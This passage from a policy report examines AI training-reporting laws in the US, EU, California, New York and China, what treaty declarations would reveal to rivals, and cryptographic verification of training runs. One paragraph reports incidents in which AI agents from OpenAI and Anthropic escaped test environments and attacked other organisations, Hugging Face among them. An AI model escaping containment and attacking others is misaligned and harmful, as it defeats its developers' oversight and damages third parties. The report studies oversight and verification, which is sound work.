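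CCIA also wanted BIS to collect less data, describe its security procedures and find a safer method than email. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a submission from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), explained that if a company emails an encrypted file and then emails the password, anyone who breaks into the recipient's inbox gets both. SIIA asked for an isolated system with controls on access and copying. The OPCW had already told its members in 2008 not to email classified declarations.

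Some of the other requests would have weakened the reports. Both associations wanted to report once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions. If reports were annual but still forecast only six months ahead, a company could plan a 29-day run just after reporting and finish it about 11 months before the government learned of it. Both associations also asked for a consistent method of counting compute, and SIIA asked BIS to align its questions with foreign reporting rules. Those changes would help a treaty by making it easier for states to compare declarations.

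Trade associations have an interest in lighter reporting requirements, and their comments may hide disagreements among their members. SIIA's members, for example, include academic publishers as well as AI developers. Still, neither association asked BIS to abandon the reporting of large training runs. They objected to how often companies would report, how much they would have to disclose and how BIS would store the information.

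### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to Taft's *Federal AI De-Regulation Begins With Day One of Trump Administration*. BIS had not yet finalized its rule. The secrecy clause still applied to the answers BIS had already received, because Congress had enacted that clause separately. Congress had not done the same for the duty to report, and a treaty that relied on an executive order could lose its American declarations after any election.

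In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency are among the bodies developing classified tests for these models.

The White House did not publish the framework for these reviews. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at White House meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models, and that the government would limit employees' access, keep detailed logs and store the models in high-security environments. These precautions resemble what the trade groups had requested in 2024. However, a government that stores a model may hold the weights themselves, whereas the 2023 order called for information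 about how companies protected them.

A developer deciding whether to take part must also consider how else the government might use what it learns. In the same month, the administration imposed and then rescinded export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access.

Congress has not replaced the voluntary system. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to publish information about it, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form any federal action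 will take.

### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires more detail about training than the topics listed for the American survey did. Under Article 53, a company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. An annex lists the contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training method and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed.

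The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must document their evaluations and report serious incidents. The documentation required under the Act covers most of the items that a treaty declaration might contain, apart from chip inventories and the weights. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can demand access to the model.

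Margoni and King (2026) describe the Act as giving different audiences different amounts of information. The authorities receive the most sensitive details in confidence, companies that build products on the model learn what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Developers must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

Article 53 applies the secrecy rules of Article 78 to everything the authorities obtain. These rules require officials and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code", according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects the developer, but a treaty secretariat would have reason to keep the same records.

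Article 78 makes exceptions to this protection by referring to the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits some disclosures, such as those that expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists trade secrets, effective enforcement and national security among the interests that the authorities must protect.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 nevertheless favours companies, because a bare claim of confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access, while regulators must show strict necessity. The post appeared a year before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it could not draw on experience of enforcement. The Act also allows fines for providers that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company may still delay an answer by disputing whether the question was necessary, and a secretariat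 bound by a similar rule could face the same argument.

### The argument over the public summary

Article 53 also requires a public summary of training content that is "sufficiently detailed". Rightsholders, such as authors, publishers and record companies, want to know whether a developer used their work, so that they can license it or sue. Developers regard the choice of data as one of their main secrets. Under the Act's recitals, the summary should be comprehensive in scope to help copyright holders enforce their rights, but it should leave out technical detail and take account of trade secrets.

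The Commission published a compulsory template in July 2025. A developer reports the amount of text in one of three ranges: below one billion tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word), from one billion to 10 trillion, or above 10 trillion. It names large public datasets and states whether it has licensed other material, but need not identify each licence. For websites it copied itself, it lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

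A developer that copied material from two million domains would name 200,000 of them in its summary. The owners of the other 1.8 million could not tell from the summary whether the developer had used their sites. A photographer with a small website would probably be among them, even if the developer had copied every picture. A major newspaper would be much more likely to be named, though the summary would not identify the articles.

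A coalition of European rightsholders' organisations called the Commission's measures a missed opportunity to protect their work. Google raised the opposite concern with the Commission when it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice that month. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of models in Europe.

A copyright holder needs to know whether a particular work is in the training data, while a competitor would benefit more from knowing the proportions and the selection method. This difference leaves some room for compromise, because a system that answered questions about individual works could help copyright holders without giving much to competitors. It would be less useful to a treaty secretariat, which would want to check the whole dataset, and someone who asked enough questions might reconstruct part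 of the list of works in the data.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing that it forced the company to give up trade secrets.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them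 to 24 August.

Developers have until August 2027 to publish a summary for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a missing summary does not necessarily mean that a company broke the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing, and reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe therefore already answer questions from a foreign public authority without their own governments as intermediaries.

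In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Secrecy rules cannot solve that problem, because a developer can make an honest declaration and still omit something it has not noticed.

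The incidents also exposed a disagreement about when the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A treaty on training would have to apply before a model escapes.

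### Redaction and public records in the American states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The documents cover risks and intended uses. The law does not require them to include a model's architecture, the amount of compute used to train it or its training data.

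A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The retention requirement makes excessive redaction easier to challenge during that period because the developer must still have the original.

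California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, by default every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The public gets an anonymized, combined account of incidents each year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, a developer could have redacted trade secrets from its published safety protocol, but the attorney general could have requested a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act much closer to California's law, although developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days that California allows.

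Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. If a record falls outside the specific exemptions in a state's AI law, the state's general disclosure law applies, and states have different tests for withholding records. In New York, an agency may withhold a company's commercial information if disclosure would cause substantial injury to the company's competitive position. Illinois also requires likely competitive harm, and the company must have claimed confidentiality when it supplied the information. Both tests resemble the one that the Supreme Court rejected for federal records in 2019. A developer that sends the same incident report to three states therefore cannot assume that every copy will receive the strongest protection.

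Congress could replace these rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original federal proposal would have displaced AB 2013 and moved the three states' frontier safety rules into federal law. By late November, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors were rewriting it so that more protective state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

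### China's filing rules

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing covers the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's assessment of its own service. The administration publishes lists of filed algorithms and registered services.

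Under Article 19 of the measures, inspectors can also require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling the data and how the algorithm works. Officials must keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential and may not "illegally provide" them to others. The article does not limit which other parts of the Chinese government may lawfully receive them.

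The measures exclude research and development that does not provide a service to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a large model for internal use without filing under them. The measures are mainly meant to control the content that services provide to the public, so they do not set a compute threshold for reporting.

### Passing reports to foreign states and international bodies

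Of the main laws, only the EU's expressly allows officials to send confidential information abroad.

| Law | Main recipient | What the public sees | Express power to send reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty of 2023, now revoked | Commerce Department | Nothing, unless the president lifts secrecy for national defence | None |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Summary of training content | To regulators in countries that have a confidentiality arrangement |
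| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Redacted safety documents and combined incident data | None |
| China's generative AI measures | Cyberspace Administration | Lists of algorithms and services | None |

Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information where necessary with "regulatory authorities of third countries" that have concluded arrangements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. It does not require the developer's consent. It also does not mention international organisations, so a treaty secretariat would need a separate legal basis. The EU could provide one by joining the treaty, because international agreements it concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. Lawmakers would still have to reconcile the secretariat's need for old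 records with the duty to delete them, and extend the rules to military models, which the AI Act excludes.

In the United States, the president could try to use the exception in the Defense Production Act by determining that keeping a report from the secretariat would harm national defence. That would be an awkward basis for routine declarations to a rival, and a later president could reverse the determination. The Act also lapses unless Congress renews it. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it provides for officials to send declarations abroad, exempts the declarations from public disclosure, and provides compensation for leaks.

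The voluntary reviews of 2026 also give foreign governments no clear way to get early access to models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner with such access.

California allows its officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets. The provision does not list foreign governments as recipients, and it does not mention the summaries of internal risks. California's public-records exemption would not protect a copy held by a federal agency, which would have to apply FOIA to it. The US Constitution bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent, so the national authority would have to be a federal agency.

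China's ban on providing secrets to others covers only illegal transfers, so another law could authorise a transfer. The 2021 Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A law implementing the treaty would have to authorise the regular declarations and specify whether a company could show data directly to visiting inspectors.

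Each government would also have to change when companies report. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is the closest rule now in force to an advance declaration. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and a provider can learn this before training ends. But the duty depends on the provider's connection with the EU market, so a laboratory that trained a model solely for its own use in another country might never have to notify the Commission.

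## What declared AI information would reveal to rivals

Under a treaty, states would share with other countries some of the information that most reporting laws keep within the country. How much a developer would lose depends on the item. The table ranks seven items that a state might have to declare, from most valuable (1) to least. The ranking is a judgement, and the details of a treaty could change the order of the middle items.

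| Item | Value to a rival firm | Value to a rival state | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | They are the finished model, ready to run |
| Training methods | 2 | 2 | They improve every later model the recipient trains |
| Data mixture | 3 | 6 | It saves a competitor many failed experiments |
| Architecture | 4 | 7 | It also saves experiments, but competitors often use similar designs |
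| Start date and duration | 5 | 4 | They show when to expect a new model |
| Compute total | 6 | 5 | It shows the scale of the run and, after release, its efficiency |
| Chip counts | 7 | 3 | They show how much AI a country could train or run in a crisis |

Weights come first because they contain the result of all the developer's other work. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, who point out that weights are the product of the developer's spending on compute, data and algorithms, and that a thief can sometimes use the whole model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, a competitor could serve a stolen model at almost no marginal cost and eliminate the original developer's advantage.

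That may overstate the value of some models. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which a model's abilities depend mainly on heavy computation each time it is used. A thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for that computation, which at commercial scale would cost much more than the training. The saving on training also shrinks over time, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a theft that saves $100 million today would save about $6 million in two years. But a government could run just a few copies for intelligence work, so weights still rank first in both columns. Only an unusually strict treaty would require a developer to hand them over.

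Training methods stay useful for longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that algorithmic secrets could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and that developers probably guard them less well than weights. Training methods rank second because a rival needs its own chips and engineers to use them.

Knowing a rival's data mixture or architecture mainly lets a developer run fewer experiments. This is valuable to a firm because experiments account for most of an AI laboratory's compute spending, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. A government benefits only if it passes the information to its own developers.

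Chip counts are more useful to governments. For example, they could show American officials whether export controls on AI chips are working. Epoch AI mentions smuggling as one way Chinese developers might obtain more chips, and a complete Chinese inventory might have to list smuggled ones. China therefore has a reason, largely unrelated to trade secrets, to resist declaring its chips.

A treaty meant only to give early warning would reveal some of what a rival state wants to know, but little of what firms value most.

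### Working back from a compute figure

Suppose a developer declares a planned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token of text. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022, which estimate how to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute, suggest about 20 tokens per parameter. If the developer follows that ratio, the compute equals 120 times the square of the number of parameters:

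parameters = √(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 120) ≈ 2 × 10¹²

The model would have about 2 trillion parameters and be trained on about 41 trillion tokens. A competitor could use the parameter count to estimate how much the model would cost to run, and perhaps what the developer would have to charge for it.

Rivals can still estimate a model's size when its compute is declared only as a band. A band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP implies between 0.9 trillion and 2.9 trillion parameters. The band covers a tenfold range of compute, but the size estimate varies only about threefold because it depends on the square root of compute.

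A band protects the timetable much better. Suppose the competitor knows that the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that training uses 40% of that peak. The cluster then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and needs about 145 days for the declared run. If the run starts on 1 March, it should finish around 24 July. The competitor could release its own model earlier, or sign up the developer's customers for a year before the new model appears. If the developer had declared the band, the competitor could work out only that the run would last between 29 and 289 days and finish between late March and mid-December.

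Once a model is on sale, competitors could compare its performance with its declared training compute to judge how efficiently its developer trains models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used about an eighth as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵, for GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. But Epoch AI labels both compute estimates "speculative". Accurate declarations would let competitors check whether the difference in efficiency was real, much as they could work out from a chemical plant's inputs and output that it had a better process.

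### Why the estimate of size can fail

The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token, so their compute depends on the number of active parameters.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B shows how large the error can be. Epoch AI lists it with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. From that compute, the formula would suggest 200 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The parameter estimate is close to the model's total size only by coincidence. Using the 22 billion active parameters instead gives about 36 trillion tokens. The formula thus overestimates the active parameters and underestimates the data, each by a factor of about nine.

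Developers also train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models with published weights were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as that ratio suggests, or 400 tokens per parameter. At that level, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model with about 460 billion active parameters, less than a quarter of the first estimate.

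Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even less reliable. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the system rewards successful attempts, so much of the compute goes into producing those attempts. The competitor would not know how much of the declared compute went to reinforcement learning. If it took half, the formula would apply only to the other half, and the estimate would fall from 2 trillion parameters to 1.4 trillion.

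These uncertainties protect a developer only if the declaration leaves out the other figures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a developer releasing a model could attest to the compute, the amount of data and the number of parameters, either publicly or to a limited audience. Under the approximation, a competitor could calculate any one of these from the other two. If a developer declared 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 500 billion active parameters, a competitor could work out that the training data was about 167 trillion tokens, or less if some of the compute went to reinforcement learning. SRI had found that engineers could reconstruct chemical firms' secrets from harmless-looking filings in the same way.

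### What a series of reports could show

A treaty could ask for totals instead of details about each run, but Mark Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) that even totals could expose a good deal. A series of aggregate reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Patterns in chip availability and failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst could compare the reports with electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements, publications and shipments of parts to estimate when a new model would be ready or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips.

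Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 chips reports only the number of chip-hours it uses each month, out of a possible 72 million. It reports 30 million a month for three months, then 70 million a month for five. A competitor could reasonably guess that the laboratory had finished its experiments and begun a large run. The five busy months total 350 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the speed assumed above, so the laboratory would have revealed the size of its run without declaring it. After two or three such cycles, a competitor could also predict when the next run would begin.

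The guess might be wrong, because the laboratory could have used the extra chip-hours to serve customers. Other evidence, such as a hiring campaign for the team that prepares models for release, could settle the question.

Daley also warns that later AI systems could infer more from stored reports. New disclosures by a developer could have the same effect. If a developer published the size and training data of one past model, a competitor could learn the developer's preferred ratio of data to parameters and use it to reinterpret the older declarations.

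Daley argues that these fears are self-reinforcing. A state that worries about what its reports reveal will supply less data. The other state then has more doubt about compliance and asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage. Better analysis can make this worse, since analysts can use the software that detects a forbidden run to infer other things from the same reports. The argument draws on the history of nuclear and biological arms control, and no AI treaty has tested it. It also depends on the reports containing information that a rival could not easily find elsewhere.

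### What rivals can learn without a treaty

Rivals can already see large data centres from above and read the job advertisements and research that companies publish. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information as possible supplements to formal verification. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, under American law, information that outsiders can readily establish from such sources is not a trade secret.

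According to Epoch AI, methods also spread when researchers gossip, change employers or reconstruct other laboratories' advances from public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Both releases helped others by showing that such a system could be built.

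Competitors can also train their own models on text that a stronger model has produced, which AI companies loosely call distillation. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its model Claude. MiniMax may have obtained an estimated 100 billion tokens, and about 4 billion can be enough to transfer much of a reasoning model's ability. Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

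If a competitor can learn this much without seeing any official documents, a declaration may reveal little more. This argument is strongest for models already on sale, because a competitor can query them as often as it can pay for, and a declaration of their compute would add little to what it learns that way.

The argument is weaker before release, when there is no model to query. Outsiders' knowledge of closed models also seems to be getting worse. Epoch AI's table gives training compute for many open-weight models, usually with some confidence, but it has no figure for several leading closed models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Declaring their compute would have given competitors a figure that full-time industry specialists had not managed to estimate.

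Competitors would also have more reason to believe a declared figure than a rumour, and to plan around it, because a false declaration could put the state in breach of the treaty. A company that might hesitate to spend heavily in response to a rumour of a large training run might go ahead if the run appeared in an official declaration.

### How long a lead lasts

If competitors can match a new model within a few months, its secrets soon lose much of their commercial value. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) have both tried to measure this lag.

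| Comparison | Estimated lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI: open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI: Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI: open-weight models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

The measured gap depends on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind, but it did worse on some of CAISI's tests, including some that are not public. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, also finds that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes both the CAISI and Epoch AI measures as incomplete because they use a simple standard setup, without the coding tools that developers train models to use.

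A model some months behind can still be a serious competitor. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue.

Competitors may catch up quickly by finding the same methods themselves, so a short lag does not prove that secrets leak. A competitor that has the right method may also still fall behind for lack of chips. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and doubts that copying can make up a gap of that size.

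A developer that declared a 145-day training run at its start, then tested the model for two months, would reveal its plan almost seven months before release. Its lead over Chinese competitors would normally last about as long after release. The competitors would learn the size and timing of the run but not how to match the result, so they would gain much less than seven months. They would gain more if the declaration also described the training methods. A report filed on the day of release would give them no head start.

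### Prosecutions for stealing AI secrets

Competitors have also obtained proprietary information through employees. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. One of its documents referred to experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

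The files Ding took described how Google's AI chips worked, how they communicated and how software joined thousands of them into one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. A count of chips would reveal none of this, but a treaty that required detailed descriptions of how chips were connected would make firms declare information similar to what he took. This suggests that chip inventories belong at the bottom of a firm's ranking only if they are plain counts.

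In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the relevant time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors could not prove a foreign government's involvement even with hundreds of files in evidence, and they would find it harder still if an official had merely repeated a figure from a declaration.

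In a more recent case, a criminal complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room in late September. Meetings there often covered research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He has not been convicted, and the complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. If the allegation is true, someone thought it was worth risking prison for information about a company's plans and progress, some of which advance declarations would also contain.

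Neither case involved stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also notes that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments about weight security.

The risk a treaty would add depends on how secure a developer already is. If a foreign intelligence service has already entered a developer's networks, that developer would lose little more through a declaration. A developer that had spent heavily on security would lose more, because its secrets would also depend on how well other people protected them.

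### The secretariat's files as a single target

A spy who wants the training plans of five developers must now break into five companies, but a treaty secretariat would hold all five sets of plans in one place. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise information and power.

Suppose the secretariat is as secure as a typical developer, each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent. Declaring information to the secretariat would then raise each developer's chance of losing it from 5% to almost 10%. The chance that all five developers lose their information in the same year would rise from about one in three million to just over 5%.

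The real increase could be smaller, because breaches are unlikely to be independent. An intelligence service able to enter one leading laboratory could probably enter others. The secretariat would also hold much less information about each developer than the developer itself does. But it would attract more attackers than any one company, and states have already targeted treaty bodies whose files had less commercial value.

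AI systems are making such attacks cheaper. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. If other software is similarly exposed, a small international body would have to install updates very quickly and could no longer assume that only wealthy governments could attack it.

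The best open models are still behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. But if the six- to seven-month lag in cyber abilities persists, anyone will be able to download a model next year with the abilities that only the leading developers' systems have today. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them or cut off someone who misuses them, as a company can by closing a customer's account for a closed model.

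Defenders can also use AI. OpenAI told AP that it had used its own models to analyse the hidden recorder and trace it to an employee. A secretariat could use AI to monitor its networks and check its software for weaknesses, but it would have to get the best systems from the developers whose declarations it held, or accept weaker ones. Relying on one developer's model could give that company access to its competitors' files, so the other developers would probably want the secretariat to run the model on its own isolated computers.

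## Checking AI training without seeing its secrets

The secretariat would be a less valuable target if developers kept their own records and sent it only the results of agreed checks. Several proposals for verifying AI treaties work this way. A developer commits to its records in a form nobody else can read, and a verifier later learns whether the training followed a rule, but not how it was done.

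Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes CIVET, a system that analyses sensor readings from nuclear warheads and gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as did Scher and Thiergart when they wrote their report. MIRI favours an international agreement to limit AI, so it has an interest in showing that governments could verify one.

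A warhead check answers one question about one object, whereas a training run lasts for months and could be subject to many rules. Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could check the claim that a run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not the claim that a company develops AI responsibly. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Examples would presumably be an inspector's visit, a cryptographic proof and a monitored data centre, respectively. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its Scientific Advisory Board, also lists hard-to-falsify audit trails and reports from the hardware itself, and warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside checks.

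### Committing to the records

The developer first computes a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one number in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The developer sends the hashes to the verifier and keeps the files. If the verifier later asks to check a file, the developer cannot substitute a doctored version, because its hash would not match the one the verifier holds.

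A hash can still reveal a short record. If the developer hashed only its compute total, a rival could hash every plausible total until one matched. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the record before hashing it.

*SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking scientists' deep-learning runs, shows what the records of a training run might contain. The scientist divides the run into segments with the same number of training steps and records, for each one, the weights and other settings at the start, a list of the batches of data, and the weights at the end. A single hash built from the hashes of all the data lets a verifier confirm that a batch belongs to the declared dataset without reading the rest of the data.

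Because these records come from the developer, Cankaya would add a second source, network taps. These simple devices on the cables would copy the data entering and leaving a group of chips, hash it and send the verifier only the hashes. A developer that left a job out of its records would then have to explain the traffic from that job.

### Rerunning a random sample

The verifier can check the records without seeing them, in five steps:

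1. After receiving the hashes, the verifier draws some segments at random. In *SciCheck* the draw depends on a number that did not exist when the scientist committed to the records, so the scientist cannot know which segments to prepare.
2. The developer loads the snapshots, data and code for those segments into a secured facility that both sides trust.
3. Computers there hash the files and compare the results with the hashes that the verifier already holds.
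4. They restore each snapshot, repeat the training steps and compare the final weights with the ones the developer recorded.
5. Only a pass or a fail leaves the facility.

A match shows that the developer trained as it claimed. Another program in the facility must then check whether that training followed the treaty, for example by adding up the compute.

If 1% of the segments are false, each random draw has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 independent draws all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance. These figures assume that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. They hardly depend on the total number of segments, so 300 draws work about as well for a billion segments as for 10,000.

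But a treaty would probably limit an amount of compute, not a percentage. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If 1% of its records were false, the developer could hide 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Cankaya calculates that if only 0.1% of records are false, detecting this with the same 95% probability takes about 3,000 samples. The largest developers would therefore need the most checks, because the same amount of hidden compute would be a smaller share of their records.

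Shorter segments take less time to rerun, but they require the developer to save more snapshots. Suppose that cluster spends 145 days on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the secured facility has 1,000 similar chips. Rerunning 300 segments of an hour each would take the facility 3.4 years. If each segment lasted a minute, the reruns would take three weeks, but the developer would need about 209,000 snapshots. At 12 bytes per parameter, a snapshot of a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 24 terabytes, so all of them would fill about 5 million terabytes.

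*SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments during training. After each pass through the data, the scientist keeps the segments drawn and deletes the rest. A frontier developer may go through most of its data only once, so it would need more frequent draws. Checking during the run also helps a treaty because, as Daley points out, a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

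### When an honest rerun does not match

Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These small differences can grow over many training steps, so an honest rerun may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly. *SciCheck* measures the gap between the two sets of final weights relative to how much the weights changed during the segment. Someone must still decide how large a gap is acceptable.

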